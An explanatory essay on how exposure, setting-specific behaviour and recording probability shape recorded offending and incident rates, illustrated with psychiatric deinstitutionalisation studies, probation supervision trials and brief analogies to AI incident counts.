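# Separating the effect of the setting from underlying risk in rates of offending and AI incidents

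## What a recorded incident rate measures

A recorded incident rate is the number of harmful events that appear in some record, such as convictions, police reports or database entries, divided by a stated amount of activity in which those events could have happened. Courts, governments and researchers use such rates to judge how dangerous a group is. The group may be psychiatric patients, people on parole, drivers or, more recently, a class of AI systems. Public incident databases now record AI failures. But the rate also changes when a group's surroundings change and the group itself does not. A man who leaves a locked ward for a flat in town has more chances to steal from a shop, and more people around him who will call the police if he does. The move may also make him calmer or angrier.

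Psychiatry faced this problem on a large scale when Western countries emptied their mental hospitals in the second half of the twentieth century. Earlier studies had found that mentally ill people committed crimes at similar or lower rates than others, according to *Clozapine-Associated Reduction in Arrest Rates of Psychotic Patients With Criminal Histories* (2001). *Criminal Offending in Schizophrenia Over a 25-Year Period Marked by Deinstitutionalization* (2004) found that in the Australian state of Victoria, 14.8% of the patients with schizophrenia who first entered public care in 1975 had a conviction, compared with 25.0% of those who first entered in 1995. Convictions also rose among their neighbours. Patients might have become more dangerous, or they might only have had more freedom and been more visible. The older studies are a weak baseline for deciding between these explanations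 because, according to the 2004 paper, there is little data on offending by mentally ill people before the hospitals emptied.

### Deinstitutionalisation

Deinstitutionalisation is the replacement of long-stay psychiatric hospitals by shorter stays and care in the community. *Mental healthcare planning* (Wancata and Friedrich, 2026) describes the old hospitals as places where people with chronic illness often lived for long periods, and where seclusion, physical restraint and violations of human rights were common. Reformers wanted hospitals to treat only acute episodes, with outpatient care, day hospitals and sheltered housing supporting patients the rest of the time. In England the number of psychiatric inpatients fell from about 143,500 at the end of 1954 to 78,200 at the end of 1978. The minister who gave Parliament those figures (Hansard, 1980) attributed the fall mainly to doctors sending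 patients home sooner, a change that had begun before 1955. *Long term trends in NHS inpatient bed provision in England, 1960–2020* (Keown, Alder and colleagues, 2025) calculates that England's NHS mental illness beds per head fell by 90.6% between 1960 and 2019/20, although part of that fall occurred because the NHS stopped counting residential care beds in 2010. American state hospitals were down to 36,150 beds in 2023, and patients committed by the criminal legal system filled 52% of them, according to *Prevention Over Punishment* (2024), a report by the Treatment Advocacy Center, a campaigning group. State hospital figures overstate the American decline somewhat, since private hospitals and psychiatric units in general hospitals grew. NRI's *Trends in Psychiatric Inpatient Capacity* counts every kind of 24-hour psychiatric place and still finds a 64% fall between 1970 and 2014. Not everyone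 left confinement, as several European countries added forensic beds, which are secure beds for patients who come through the courts.

### Three factors in every count

For one group in one setting *s*, the expected number of recorded incidents is a product:

**recorded incidents = T(s) × h(s) × q(s)**

A setting means the conditions under which a person or an AI system acts: the place, the supervision, the freedom or permissions, and who is watching. The factors are:

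- *T*, exposure: the amount of activity in which an incident could happen, in whatever unit fits the case (person-years, miles driven, runs of an AI agent).
- *h*, the number of incidents that truly happen per unit of exposure.
- *q*, the recording probability: the chance that an incident which happened enters the record that someone is counting.

If an analyst divides the recorded incidents by exposure, *T*, then *T* cancels and the recorded rate is *h* × *q*. If she divides by something else, such as the number of patients on a register, the rate still depends on *T*, so more freedom will look like worse behaviour.

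Most groups are mixed, and most people spend the year in more than one setting. In that case one works out the product for each subgroup *g* in each setting *s*, and adds:

**recorded incidents = Σ T_g(s) × h_g(s) × q_g(s), over all g and s**

All of this follows from how the rate is defined and doesn't depend on any view about psychiatry. Claims become disputable when they assume that one of the factors stayed constant. For instance, anyone who reads a rise in convictions as a rise in dangerousness assumes that exposure, recording and the make-up of the group did not change while the hospitals closed.

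A ward and a street probably differ most in how offences are recorded. A psychiatric patient who hits a nurse has committed an assault, but for most of the twentieth century hospitals dealt with such assaults themselves. Rachlin, in *The Prosecution of Violent Psychiatric Inpatients* (1994), dates the first reported case of an arrest and prosecution for such an assault to 1978, and the second to seven years later. *Characteristics of state hospital patients arrested for offenses committed during hospitalization* (1995) reports that police arrested 73 inpatients at two New York state hospitals over 30 months for offences on the premises, and that arrests became more frequent during that period. It describes the practice as still relatively new. The arrests alone cannot show whether the patients had grown more violent or the staff had become quicker to call the police.

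Outside hospitals, the chance of a police report is much higher. In the United States in 2024, the police heard of 40% of simple assaults and 69% of aggravated ones. In *Nurses' Decisions to Press Charges Against Hypothetical Patients Who Exhibit Violent Behavior*, Copeland, Tipton and colleagues (2026) compare these figures with an Australian study in which 27% of assaulted nurses complained to the police and 28% of those charges ended in a finding of guilt, or about eight findings of guilt for every hundred assaulted nurses. Copeland and colleagues then gave 499 American hospital nurses three hypothetical cases of violent patients, and most said they would not press charges in any of them, though only 13% of the nurses invited responded, so the exact shares deserve little weight. The Australian figures also show that *q* depends on which record is being used, because the same assault is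 far less likely to reach a list of convictions than a police log.

True incident rates also differ between settings. Acute psychiatric wards see more patient violence than community settings do, and a meta-analysis cited in *Places of safety* (2022) found that 17% of patients on acute units in rich countries threatened or committed violence during their stay. A much larger German survey, *Incidents of aggression in German psychiatric hospitals* (2021), found aggression in about 8% of admissions. One of its ten hospitals reported significantly less aggression than the others, but it had only begun collecting the data in 2018, and its figure jumped the next year. The survey attributes the hospital's low figure to underreporting, so some of the variation in a study built to measure *h* came from *q*.

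### An invented example

Suppose that 1,000 patients cause an average of 0.15 incidents each per year spent in hospital, and that 2% of those incidents are recorded. In the community, the same patients cause an average of 0.10 incidents each per year, and 40% are recorded. (The 40% figure is reasonable for police reports but would be far too high for convictions.) A policy change then reduces the share of their time that the patients spend in hospital from 80% to 10%.

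| | Person-years in hospital | Person-years in community | True incidents a year | Recorded incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 800 | 200 | 120 + 20 = 140 | 2.4 + 8 = 10.4 |
| After | 100 | 900 | 15 + 90 = 105 | 0.3 + 36 = 36.3 |

Recorded incidents rise by a factor of three and a half while true incidents fall by a quarter. Each patient still causes 0.15 incidents a year in hospital and 0.10 outside. The entire recorded increase comes from moving person-years out of hospital, where almost no incidents are recorded.

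The record would also show 36.3 incidents if the patients had stayed in hospital for 80% of the time and become about 3.5 times as violent in both places, but there would then have been 489 true incidents instead of 105. An official who sees only the recorded total cannot tell which account is correct, and the two call for opposite policies.

It is just as hard to tell from recorded incidents whether true incidents rose or fell. Suppose the community rate were 0.20 instead of 0.10, so that patients behaved worse outside than inside. When the policy changed, true incidents would rise from 160 to 195, and recorded incidents from 18.4 to 72.3. Recorded incidents would therefore increase by a factor of 3.9, compared with 3.5 in the version where the policy prevented harm, and nobody would notice that difference in a real series of crime figures.

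The forecast has to be calculated for each setting and then summed, because incidents are most frequent where recording is rarest. Before the change, the patients' average incident rate is 0.14, and the recording probability, averaged over their time, is 9.6%. Multiplying these averages gives a forecast of 13.4 recorded incidents, whereas summing setting by setting gives the correct figure of 10.4.

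One partial remedy is to count only time at liberty, the part of the follow-up period that a person spends outside hospital or prison. Wessely, Castle and colleagues (1994), in *The criminal careers of incident cases of schizophrenia*, calculated conviction rates this way for patients in south London, reasoning that people in hospital or prison are "unlikely to acquire convictions". In the invented example, the correction removes the apparent increase. The rate is 0.04 a year both for 8 recorded community incidents over 200 person-years at liberty and for 36 over 900. But the correction treats a month in hospital as time without exposure, when incidents there happened but went unrecorded. It therefore leaves out the 120 incidents a year against nurses and fellow patients on the wards. That omission matters a great deal when judging whether the policy made people safer, though not when judging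 whether patients changed.

### Why risk needs a setting

Removing the effects of exposure and recording from a person's recorded rate leaves *h*, which is still specific to a setting and so does not measure dangerousness as such. A person has no rate of causing harm independent of setting, because they are always in one, with or without access to alcohol, among certain people, and under some degree of supervision.

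Two more invented patients differ in where they cause incidents. The first causes 0.30 incidents a year on a ward, where he lashes out when staff refuse him leave, and 0.05 at home. The second causes 0.10 a year on the ward and 0.20 when he is out, because he drinks and fights. Ward staff will consider the first man more dangerous and neighbours the second, and both will be right about the setting they know. We can't say which man is more dangerous without specifying the setting.

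"Underlying risk" has to mean the rate at which a person, group or system would cause harm in one named reference setting. The choice of reference depends on the decision being made. For a hospital discharge it might be a flat with a weekly nurse's visit, and for an AI model it might be a fixed set of tools and safeguards. The setting effect is the part of a difference in rates that comes from the setting, through time at risk, behaviour or recording. The choice of reference would hardly matter if moving from ward to community multiplied everybody's rate by the same factor, because the ranking of people and the ratios between their rates would stay the same. Calling one person "more dangerous" than another without naming a setting would then do no harm. This should not be assumed of real patients without evidence.

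Sometimes the condition under study also affects the setting people live in. In Psychiatric News' *Psychiatrists Disagree About Crime-Schizophrenia Link* (2004), Edward Mulvey, who directed law and psychiatry research at a Pittsburgh psychiatric institute, said of the Victorian research that schizophrenia pushes people down the social scale, and "living in a tough neighborhood gets you in more fights". A researcher who takes the neighbourhoods where patients actually end up as the reference should count those extra fights towards the patient's underlying risk, while one who takes an average neighbourhood should exclude them, which will make the illness look less dangerous. Either choice is defensible if the researcher states it. Mulvey doubted that any study of this type could fully control for such differences in circumstances and opportunity.

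### Three questions that people confuse

Arguments about deinstitutionalisation often run together three questions that need different evidence.

*Is the group more dangerous in the same conditions?* Answering this means comparing *h* in a fixed reference setting between two dates or two groups. In the invented example the answer is no, because neither of the patients' two rates changed. With real data, a researcher has to hold exposure and recording equal, or correct for differences in them, and check that the later group consists of the same kind of people. If hospitals start admitting more people with drug problems, the average can rise without any individual becoming more dangerous, which is a composition effect.

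*Does the setting change behaviour?* This question compares the same people in different settings. In the example, which assumes that each patient's rate depends only on where he is, the same patients cause a third fewer incidents per year outside the ward. The effect is harder to establish for real wards. People enter an acute ward when they are most disturbed, so a high rate of violence there may reflect their condition at the time rather than the ward itself. A man discharged in that condition might still have a rate of 0.15 at home, or a higher one. Evidence on the question has to come from similar people in similar states who were sent to different places for reasons other than their illness.

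*Does the policy change total harm?* This question calls for the sum of *T* × *h* over every setting, leaving out *q*. In the example, true incidents fall from 140 to 105, so on a plain count the policy helped. But a plain count may be the wrong measure, because incidents differ in severity and affect different people, with nurses and other patients harmed before the change and families and passers-by after it. If the average incident in the community did 1.5 times as much harm as the average incident on a ward, total harm would be the same before the change (120 + 30 = 150 units) and after it (15 + 135 = 150). Exposure can also grow, although it could not in the example, where the number of patients is fixed at 1,000. An AI system that causes half as many incidents per run as its predecessor but makes ten times as many runs causes five times as many incidents, so its developer can truthfully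 report a lower rate while its critics truthfully report a higher total.

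## How a setting changes time at risk, behaviour and recording

Time at risk is usually the easiest of the three factors in a recorded rate to measure, because hospitals and prisons keep dates of admission and release. Researchers count it in person-years. Ten person-years can be one person followed for ten years or ten people followed for a year each. Some studies ignore the dates and divide by calendar time, as if everyone had been free throughout. If one group spends much of the period locked up, this understates its rate of offending while free.

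Suppose 100 patients each spend half the year in hospital and half at liberty, and receive 10 convictions between them, all for offences committed outside hospital. A hundred of their neighbours, at liberty all year, receive 20. Both groups have a rate of 0.20 convictions per person-year at liberty, because the patients had only 50 such person-years and the neighbours had 100. If the patients' time in hospital is also counted, their rate falls to 0.10 and they look half as likely to offend as their neighbours.

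Person-years also have a weakness, because they treat all time at risk as interchangeable. A man who is free from January to June contributes half a year, and so does a man who is free for thirteen separate fortnights between admissions, though the second man is probably recovering from one episode or developing the next for most of that time.

### The Camberwell study

The south London study by Wessely and colleagues shows how much work the correction takes and how much it changes the results. Camberwell, a mostly working-class district, had a register of everyone who came into contact with its psychiatric services. The researchers took 538 people who first appeared on it between 1965 and 1984 with schizophrenia or a related psychosis. They chose as a control for each the next person on the register of the same sex and similar age who had any other psychiatric diagnosis. The study therefore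 compares people with schizophrenia to people with conditions such as depression, alcoholism and personality disorder, rather than to healthy people.

Each person's time at risk began at age ten, the age of criminal responsibility, or on arrival in the United Kingdom if that was later. It excluded every spell in hospital or prison and ended at death, emigration or the start of 1990. Some criminal records lacked a release date, so the researchers calculated it from the sentence length, assuming the maximum remission. They also used letters in the case notes to trace admissions to hospitals outside the district. Any stay they missed would have counted as time at liberty and lowered the rate for that person's group.

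| | Offences | Years at liberty | Offences per 100 years at liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with schizophrenia | 574 | 8,367 | 6.9 |
| Male controls | 633 | 9,536 | 6.6 |
| Women with schizophrenia | 123 | 10,467 | 1.2 |
| Female controls | 41 | 11,498 | 0.4 |

The 279 men with schizophrenia had 0.91 times as many convictions per head as the 279 male controls. But they also had about four years less at liberty each (30 against 34), and the ratio per year at liberty was 1.03. Correcting for time at liberty therefore changes the result in this sample, but only from slightly fewer convictions to about the same rate. Hospital stays account for only part of the four-year difference, because deaths, prison terms and time abroad also reduce time at liberty.

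For women the ratio was 3.3 overall and about 3 for both violence and theft, based on small numbers. One woman with schizophrenia had more than 100 convictions for prostitution. The researchers coded her as having two offences, because counting them all could have nearly doubled the total for her group. Adjusting for social class and ethnicity lowered the women's overall ratio to 2.1.

The paper's most quoted finding is on violence by men, for which it gives three different ratios. The summary gives 3.8, while the results table gives 2.1 for the broad diagnosis that the researchers used to select the cases and 3.1 for a stricter definition of schizophrenia. The wording in the discussion, "at least twice", seems the safest reading.

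The overall ratio of 1.03 for men can also mislead, because it averages two opposite results. Among Afro-Caribbean men, those with schizophrenia had 3.4 times the conviction rate of the controls, while among all other men they had 0.6 times the rate. Surveys in London had found that the police were more likely to arrest Afro-Caribbean people, but such a bias would raise the convictions of the Afro-Caribbean controls too. It could produce a gap within that group only if the police treated ill black men differently from other black men. Wessely and colleagues point instead to a number of young black men with early, severe illness and repeated convictions.

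Researchers had argued from a smaller study of twins that deinstitutionalisation pushed up convictions faster among the mentally ill than among others. In Camberwell, the risk of a first conviction rose both in people with schizophrenia and in the comparison group of other patients. The researchers there tested whether it rose faster in people with schizophrenia. The hazard ratio for an extra rise was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.21), where 1 means no difference. They measured time as years of age up to the first conviction, and don't describe subtracting time spent in hospital. If hospital stays were getting shorter, the growing freedom of people with schizophrenia should have produced an apparent extra rise by itself, but none appeared. This is decent evidence against the idea that they were becoming more prone to crime relative to other patients, though only about 250 people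 were convicted in this one district, and the interval allows for a modest difference in either direction.

There is a deeper problem with time at liberty, and better hospital records would not cure it. People do not enter hospital at random moments. Violent behaviour is a common reason for admission, and Wessely and colleagues report that in their own sample violence or contact with the police went together with the decision to admit. Imagine a man who hits his brother on 1 March, goes into hospital the next day and comes home calm in June. His clock stops for exactly the weeks in which he was most likely to hit someone again. His rate per year at liberty is a rate for a world in which hospitals take him in at such moments. Close the beds, and the months he gets back are his worst ones, so his rate at liberty may well rise even though his illness is no different. (Whether the admission itself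 makes him more or less violent afterwards is a separate matter.)

### Behaviour on a ward and outside it

The true number of incidents per year depends partly on whom a person meets. Young, Brady and colleagues (2009), in *Prosecution of physical assaults by psychiatric in-patients in Northern Ireland*, examined 245 assaults that staff at three hospitals reported in 2003. Nurses were the victims in half of them and other patients in 36%. A patient living at home would have met almost none of these people. He would have met family, neighbours and people at the pub, whom he can't reach while he is on the ward.

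We can split the true incident rate, *h*, into the number of encounters and the chance that an encounter turns violent. Suppose a patient on a crowded ward has 40 encounters a day and one in 100,000 ends in an assault, which makes about 0.15 assaults a year. At home he has 5 encounters a day, but he has stopped taking his medication and is drinking, so one in 20,000 ends in an assault, which makes about 0.09 a year. The ward has the higher rate of violence even though each encounter there is one-fifth as likely to end in an assault. A hospital manager could therefore be right that treatment was working even if a nurse was also right that she was more likely to be hit than the patient's sister.

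Other features of a setting can raise or lower offending. Confinement and refusals of leave provoke some patients, but staff can step in early. In the Northern Irish hospitals, they responded to nearly half of the assaults by talking the patient down, and used physical restraint in a third and rapid sedation in a fifth. Alcohol and drugs are also harder to get on a ward than on most streets. In Camberwell, substance abuse roughly doubled the risk of a first conviction among people with schizophrenia, and Wessely and colleagues estimated that convictions would have fallen by about 17% without it. Neighbourhoods also differ in how easy it is to get into trouble, so some researchers match each patient with people from the same area. Supervision outside hospital can impose some of the same restrictions as a ward. Doleac and LaForest (2022), reviewing probation and parole, describe rules such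 as staying home at night and not drinking as ways of keeping people out of risky situations, in addition to any deterrence from the threat of punishment.

Researchers measuring behaviour on a ward mostly rely on incident forms filled in by staff, and the choice of denominator matters as much there as it does outside. *Characteristics of Assaultive Patients Whom Inpatient Psychiatric Staff Report to Law Enforcement* (2022), a study of a 119-bed American hospital, identified 124 assaults on staff and 105 on other people in 9,654 admissions, or 2.4 assaults per hundred admissions. The average stay was only 11.9 days, so the admissions add up to about 315 person-years, and the rate is about 0.7 assaults per person-year on the ward. A figure per admission depends on length of stay as well as on conduct. If a hospital discharges its patients sooner, that figure should fall even if its wards are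 just as violent on any given day.

A few people can also account for a large share of the count. In Northern Ireland, seven patients committed 57 of the 245 assaults. Moving those seven elsewhere would have cut the wards' total by almost a quarter, even if the wards were run exactly as before.

### Assaults that never reach the police

The same 245 assaults show how little of what happens on a ward gets into a criminal record. Somebody called the police about 10 of them (4%), and in three of those cases the caller was another patient. Police interviewed the assailant in three cases, which led to two cautions and one prosecution. A researcher counting prosecutions would find one assault where the hospital forms recorded 245. Young and colleagues also found that the hospitals filled in the forms inconsistently.

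Seventy per cent of the assaults caused no injury, which partly explains why staff made so few calls to the police. But if they had called only for the remaining 30%, they would still have made about 73 calls, seven times the actual number.

*Psychiatric in-patients, violence and the criminal justice system* (Wilson, Murray and colleagues, 2012), by three forensic psychiatrists and a police officer, gives several reasons why patients' violence goes unreported to the police. Clinicians tend to think that patients cannot be fully responsible for what they do, or that prosecution will harm them. Some staff take an assault as a sign that they did their own job badly. Prosecutors had also begun asking the patient's psychiatrist, before deciding on any charge, whether the patient knew right from wrong at the time, which the four writers considered a question for a court. They wanted hospitals to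 report all non-trivial violence. If every hospital did so, police figures for violence by psychiatric patients would jump, and newspaper readers might wrongly conclude that the patients had become more violent.

Reporting might also change behaviour. Wilson and colleagues expected prosecution to discourage patients from hitting people, and they say that police forces reduced violence in hospitals by assigning local officers to them, though they give no figures. If they are right, *q* and *h* are linked, and when a hospital starts reporting, its recorded assaults could rise while the actual number falls.

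The American hospital study found a higher rate of reporting. Staff pursued charges after 27 of the 124 assaults on staff, or 22%, though the two studies are not strictly comparable because the American one left out assaults on other patients. The odds that staff would pursue charges were about twice as high if the patient had a criminal history and about seven times as high if he had a chronic psychotic illness. They fell by about 8% with each additional year of the patient's age. With only 27 reports, these estimates are imprecise, and the one for psychosis could be anywhere from 1.5 to 35. Still, if they are even roughly right, the chance that an assault is recorded depends on the patient as well as the place. This complicates much of the research on who reoffends. In Camberwell, the strongest predictor of a conviction after the onset of illness was an earlier conviction. That may be partly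 because people with a record are easier to report, arrest and convict.

The formula from the first section makes the general difficulty plain. When a researcher compares two groups per year at liberty, exposure drops out, but

**ratio of recorded rates = ratio of true rates × ratio of recording probabilities**

The Camberwell ratio of 1.03 for men measures a difference in behaviour only if the courts were equally likely to convict men with schizophrenia and controls for the same acts. Wessely and colleagues argue that choosing controls who were also psychiatric patients makes this more plausible, but they also note that minor offences by people with schizophrenia often end without a conviction even when the police know of them. If a man with schizophrenia was only half as likely as a control to be convicted of a given offence, the true ratio would be about 2. Crash statistics have the same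 weakness when two groups of drivers report collisions above different damage thresholds.

Records of violence remain far from complete after patients leave hospital. Hardin and Scurich (2022), in *The dark figure of violence committed by discharged psychiatric inpatients*, compared official detection with discharged patients' own reports and found that official sources had detected only 5% of the violent individuals. That is far below the 40% of simple assaults that American police hear about, although the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of assaults. A person who has been violent several times has had several chances to be detected, so the share of *incidents* detected was probably lower still.

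This matters for the invented example in the first section, where recorded incidents rose three and a half times after patients left hospital because 40% of incidents in the community reached the record. With 5% in place of 40% and everything else unchanged, recorded incidents rise from 3.4 to 4.8 a year, or about 40%. True incidents still fall by a quarter, so the record still shows the wrong direction of change, but the size of its error depends almost entirely on a number that researchers have rarely measured.

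### Closer supervision and recorded failure

Probation and parole offer a cleaner test of the effect of being watched, because researchers have randomly assigned people to closer or looser supervision. Intensive supervision programmes spread to every American state in the 1980s. The researcher Joan Petersilia told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the programmes' backers thought closer watching and more threats would keep offenders out of trouble.

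*Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole* (Petersilia and Turner, 1993) reports on trials at 14 sites in nine states with about 2,000 offenders, none of whom was serving a sentence for a violent crime at the time. Those in the intensive programmes saw their officers face to face an average of 5.8 times a month, compared with 1.6 times under routine supervision. They also faced unannounced drug tests and stricter enforcement of the rules. The researchers followed both groups for a year and counted new arrests and technical violations, which are breaches of the supervision rules such as missing an appointment, breaking a curfew or failing a drug test.

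Police arrested 37% of the intensively supervised offenders and 33% of the controls. Officers recorded technical violations against 65% of the intensive group and 38% of the controls, and 24% and 15% respectively went back to prison. The averages for arrests and violations are not strictly comparable, because the intensive figures pool all 14 sites while the control figures come only from the eight where controls were under routine supervision. Comparisons within a single site avoid this problem.

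| Site | New arrest: intensive / control | Technical violation: intensive / control | Returned to prison: intensive / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 44% / 40% | 81% / 33% | 35% / 20% |
| Seattle | 46% / 36% | 73% / 48% | 6% / 5% |
| Contra Costa | 29% / 27% | 64% / 41% | 2% / 4% |
| Winchester | 25% / 12% | 64% / 36% | 14% / 8% |
| Ventura | 32% / 53% | 70% / 73% | 23% / 28% |

In the first four rows, the difference in violations is statistically significant, but the difference in arrests is not. Earlier reports on the California sites had similar results. In *Intensive Supervision for High-Risk Probationers*, Petersilia and Turner (1990) describe the arrest rates there as virtually identical to those under routine supervision.

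Closer supervision produces more violations even when conduct stays the same, because there are more rules to break and more occasions for an officer to notice. In Contra Costa, the intensive group took about 20 drug tests a year and the controls about 2. A probationer in either group who would test positive on one day in ten has a 19% chance of failing at least one test during the year with 2 tests, and an 88% chance with 20. Counting violations as failures can therefore make intensive supervision appear to have made people worse. Readers could draw that conclusion from CrimeSolutions' *Texas Intensive Supervision Parole (Houston and Dallas)*, a page on the US Justice Department's site for rating programmes, which describes the Houston result as a negative effect on technical violations.

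Arrests are harder to interpret. Extra rules cannot directly increase them, because the police make arrests under laws that apply to everyone, but closer monitoring can still raise the chance that a crime leads to an arrest. "Intensive supervision can turn up more delinquent behavior than routine supervision," Ventura County's chief probation officer told the Los Angeles Times. Participants in Contra Costa told interviewers they thought they were more likely than people on routine probation to be caught for violations.

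The Houston trial shows how the three factors combine. The ratio of the intensive group's arrest figure to the controls' was 44 to 40, or 1.10. By the end of the year, however, about 30% of the intensive group were in prison, compared with 18% of the controls, so the intensive group had less time in which to be arrested. If the prisoners in both groups had gone in halfway through the year on average, correcting for time at liberty raises the ratio to about 1.18. Suppose also that closer watching made a given crime a quarter more likely to end in arrest. Dividing by 1.25 brings the ratio down to 0.94, which would mean a slight fall in actual offending. The quarter is a guess, because the trial's records don't show the real figure. Since random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, we can attribute the difference in the record to the programme, but we can't tell how much of it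 was crime and how much was detection.

Ventura was the exception. The intensive group there had far fewer arrests than the controls, a statistically significant difference. Better detection would have increased arrests, and extra time in prison cannot explain the difference, since slightly fewer of the intensive group returned to prison. Close supervision seems to have reduced crime there, although with 14 sites one such result could easily occur by chance. Ventura's controls also saw their officers three times a month, about twice as often as under routine supervision elsewhere, which may be why the two groups had similar numbers of violations.

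### Whether violations stand in for crimes

Officials who send people back to prison for breaking the rules can reasonably argue that this prevents crime. A parolee who stops turning up and fails his drug tests may be on his way to committing a burglary. If so, the violation is an early sign of real offending, and sending him back to prison prevents the burglary. On this view, a programme with many violations and no more arrests than usual is working as intended.

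Petersilia and Turner tested this in the California and Texas programmes by checking whether people with more violations also had more arrests. They found few statistically significant relationships and concluded that violators were no more likely than others to be arrested for new crimes. This test is weakened by the fact that sending violators to prison cuts their time at liberty. A parolee who goes back to prison in March for a failed drug test cannot be arrested for a burglary in June. If violators were more dangerous, their arrest counts would therefore understate the difference. A fairer test would compare arrests per month at liberty, or include only places where violations do not lead to prison.

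Washington State's legislature barred prison as a punishment for technical violations and capped the penalty at 60 days in jail. Officials believed that fewer people lost their parole or probation afterwards and that arrests for new crimes stayed roughly the same, but nobody had studied this properly when Petersilia and Turner wrote. A later randomised trial in Philadelphia loosened supervision. According to CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Low-Intensity Community Supervision Experiment*, there was no evidence that this affected later crime. However, the people in that trial were low-risk, so it is weak evidence about the drug users with long records who filled the intensive programmes.

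The term "violation" also usually covers both breaches that are not crimes and crimes that nobody prosecutes as such (Petersilia and Turner, 1991). A failed drug test can be both a broken condition and evidence of illegal possession, while a missed appointment is only a broken condition. When the two kinds are counted together, neither side can win the argument about violations. Separate counts would help. So would confidential interviews like those that uncovered so much unrecorded violence among discharged patients, because a probationer's own account of his crimes does not depend on how often an officer checks on him.

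## Comparing patient cohorts with matched neighbours

Researchers could randomly assign probationers to close or loose supervision, but no government closed its mental hospitals at random. When a whole state closes its hospitals, every new patient gets community care, so researchers can compare them only with patients who fell ill years earlier, when the police, the courts and the crime rate may all have been different. A study of closure therefore needs to estimate how much patients' convictions would have risen without it. Researchers can base this estimate on the patients' neighbours, who lived through the same changes in crime and policing but mostly did not need psychiatric hospital care.

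The Australian state of Victoria is a good place to try this, because its psychiatric hospitals closed quickly and almost completely. In 1975 they had about 5,000 beds, or 18 per 10,000 people. The first of the large asylums closed in 1985 and the last in 1993. Apart from a small forensic hospital, that left about 620 beds in general hospitals, or 1.8 per 10,000. In *Criminal Offending in Schizophrenia Over a 25-Year Period Marked by Deinstitutionalization*, Wallace, Mullen and Burgess used these closures to test the common belief that community care had led to more crime.

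### How the Victorian study worked

The researchers started from the state's psychiatric case register, which covers 95% of public mental health services. They took everyone who first came into contact with those services in 1975, 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995, and whom psychiatrists diagnosed with schizophrenia both then and on at least two-thirds of later contacts. That gave them five cohorts, each made up of people who entered care in the same year, with 2,861 patients in total. (The 1995 cohort also includes some people from 1994 whose data reached the register late.)

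The researchers matched each patient with a control of the same sex, year of birth and neighbourhood, drawn from jury lists. Victoria picks potential jurors at random from the electoral roll, and the authorities check each one's criminal record. Registration is compulsory, so the roll includes about 98% of adults, and people stay on it after a conviction unless they are serving more than five years in prison. The state therefore already had criminal record checks for ordinary residents, most of whom had no record.

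The researchers then searched the police database for each patient's name, sex and date of birth, using the procedure for vetting jurors. They counted the people with a conviction at any time up to the search, and those with one in the five years after first contact with psychiatric services. For each control, the five years began at the matching patient's first contact.

Finally, the study compared patients with their matched neighbours in each cohort. If closing the hospitals made patients offend more, patients' convictions should rise more than their neighbours' between the 1975 and 1995 cohorts. If the cause was something that affected everyone, such as stricter policing, the two should rise together. Economists call this comparison "difference in differences".

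The same group had first tried the method on only the 1975 and 1985 cohorts. Patients were 3.5 times as likely as controls to have a conviction in the first cohort (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 5.5) and 3.0 times as likely in the second (1.9 to 4.9). These intervals are wide enough that the true ratio could have risen or fallen substantially between the cohorts. Most of the asylums were also still open in 1985, and the later study continued the comparison until after the last one closed.

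### Relative and absolute gaps

Convictions rose in both groups. The percentages below come from Wallace and colleagues, and the gaps and odds ratios follow from them by arithmetic.

| Share with a conviction | Patients, 1975 → 1995 | Controls, 1975 → 1995 | Gap in percentage points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence, lifetime to date | 14.8% → 25.0% | 5.1% → 9.6% | 9.7 → 15.4 | 3.2 → 3.1 |
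| Any offence, five years after first contact | 7.4% → 11.9% | 1.7% → 2.6% | 5.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 5.1 |
| Violent offence, lifetime to date | 6.6% → 10.3% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 5.5 → 7.5 | 6.4 → 4.0 |

The odds of a conviction are the share of people who have one divided by the share who do not. The odds were 14.8 / 85.2, or 0.174, for the 1975 patients and 5.1 / 94.9, or 0.054, for their controls. Dividing the patients' odds by the controls' odds gives the odds ratio of 3.2.

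The difference in lifetime convictions between patients and their neighbours barely changed in relative terms, but grew by more than half in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues relied on the odds ratios, found no consistent trend across the five cohorts, and concluded that convictions had risen at a similar rate in both groups.

The absolute gap between patients and their neighbours is the right figure for planning services. In the 1975 cohort, about 30 of every 200 patients had a conviction by the end of the study, compared with about 10 of every 200 neighbours. In the 1995 cohort, the figures were 50 and about 19. The excess among patients therefore rose from about 19 people per 200 to 31, and each of the extra 12 needs a lawyer and perhaps a prison psychiatrist, regardless of whether the odds ratio changed. Wallace and colleagues accept that clinicians could reasonably have experienced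 this as a bigger increase than the one in the general population.

Whether closure *caused* any of the rise depends on how the influences that raised convictions among the neighbours would have affected the patients if the hospitals had stayed open. If those influences added the same number of percentage points to everyone's conviction rate, they alone would have raised the patients' figure from 14.8% to 19.3%. Closure, or something else peculiar to patients, would then account for the remaining 5.7 points. If they multiplied everyone's odds of conviction by the same factor, the patients would have reached 25.6% without any closures, slightly above the actual 25.0%. If they multiplied everyone's probability of conviction by the same factor, the patients would have reached 27.9%, and one could argue that community care had reduced offending.

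We cannot tell from the conviction figures which of these assumptions is right. Multiplication seems more natural for changes in policing, because if the police start solving twice as many thefts, a man who steals every week will gain more additional convictions than a man who steals once a year. Addition would suit a change such as a new traffic offence that patients and neighbours commit equally often. The relative comparison is therefore probably better for the causal question, but it rests on an assumption about how crime trends work, and a researcher who preferred the other assumption could draw the opposite conclusion from the same table.

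The relative comparison is also imprecise. If each cohort had the average size of 572 patients, a rough calculation that treats patients and controls as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in the lifetime odds ratio between 1975 and 1995 that runs from a fall of about 44% to a rise of about 69%. The three cohorts in between narrow the range somewhat, but if closure had raised patients' odds of conviction by a quarter relative to their neighbours', the study would probably still have missed it. The figures for violence are weaker still, because only 52 controls across all five cohorts had a violent conviction. The drop in that odds ratio from 6.4 to 4.0 may well be due to chance.

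Counting people with at least one conviction also misses repeat offending. Patients with a record averaged 14.2 convictions each, compared with 5.0 for controls with a record. If closure gave a habitual shoplifter with a record more time to steal, his further convictions would not change any percentage in the table.

### Unequal years at risk

The police search took place in 2001, about 26 years after the 1975 patients entered care but only about six years after the 1995 patients did. The earlier cohorts therefore had more time to get further convictions, and they were also older on average. They still had fewer convictions, so the lifetime figures probably understate how much offending rose from one generation of patients to the next. The controls were born in the same years as the patients, so these differences affect both groups and distort the ratio between them less.

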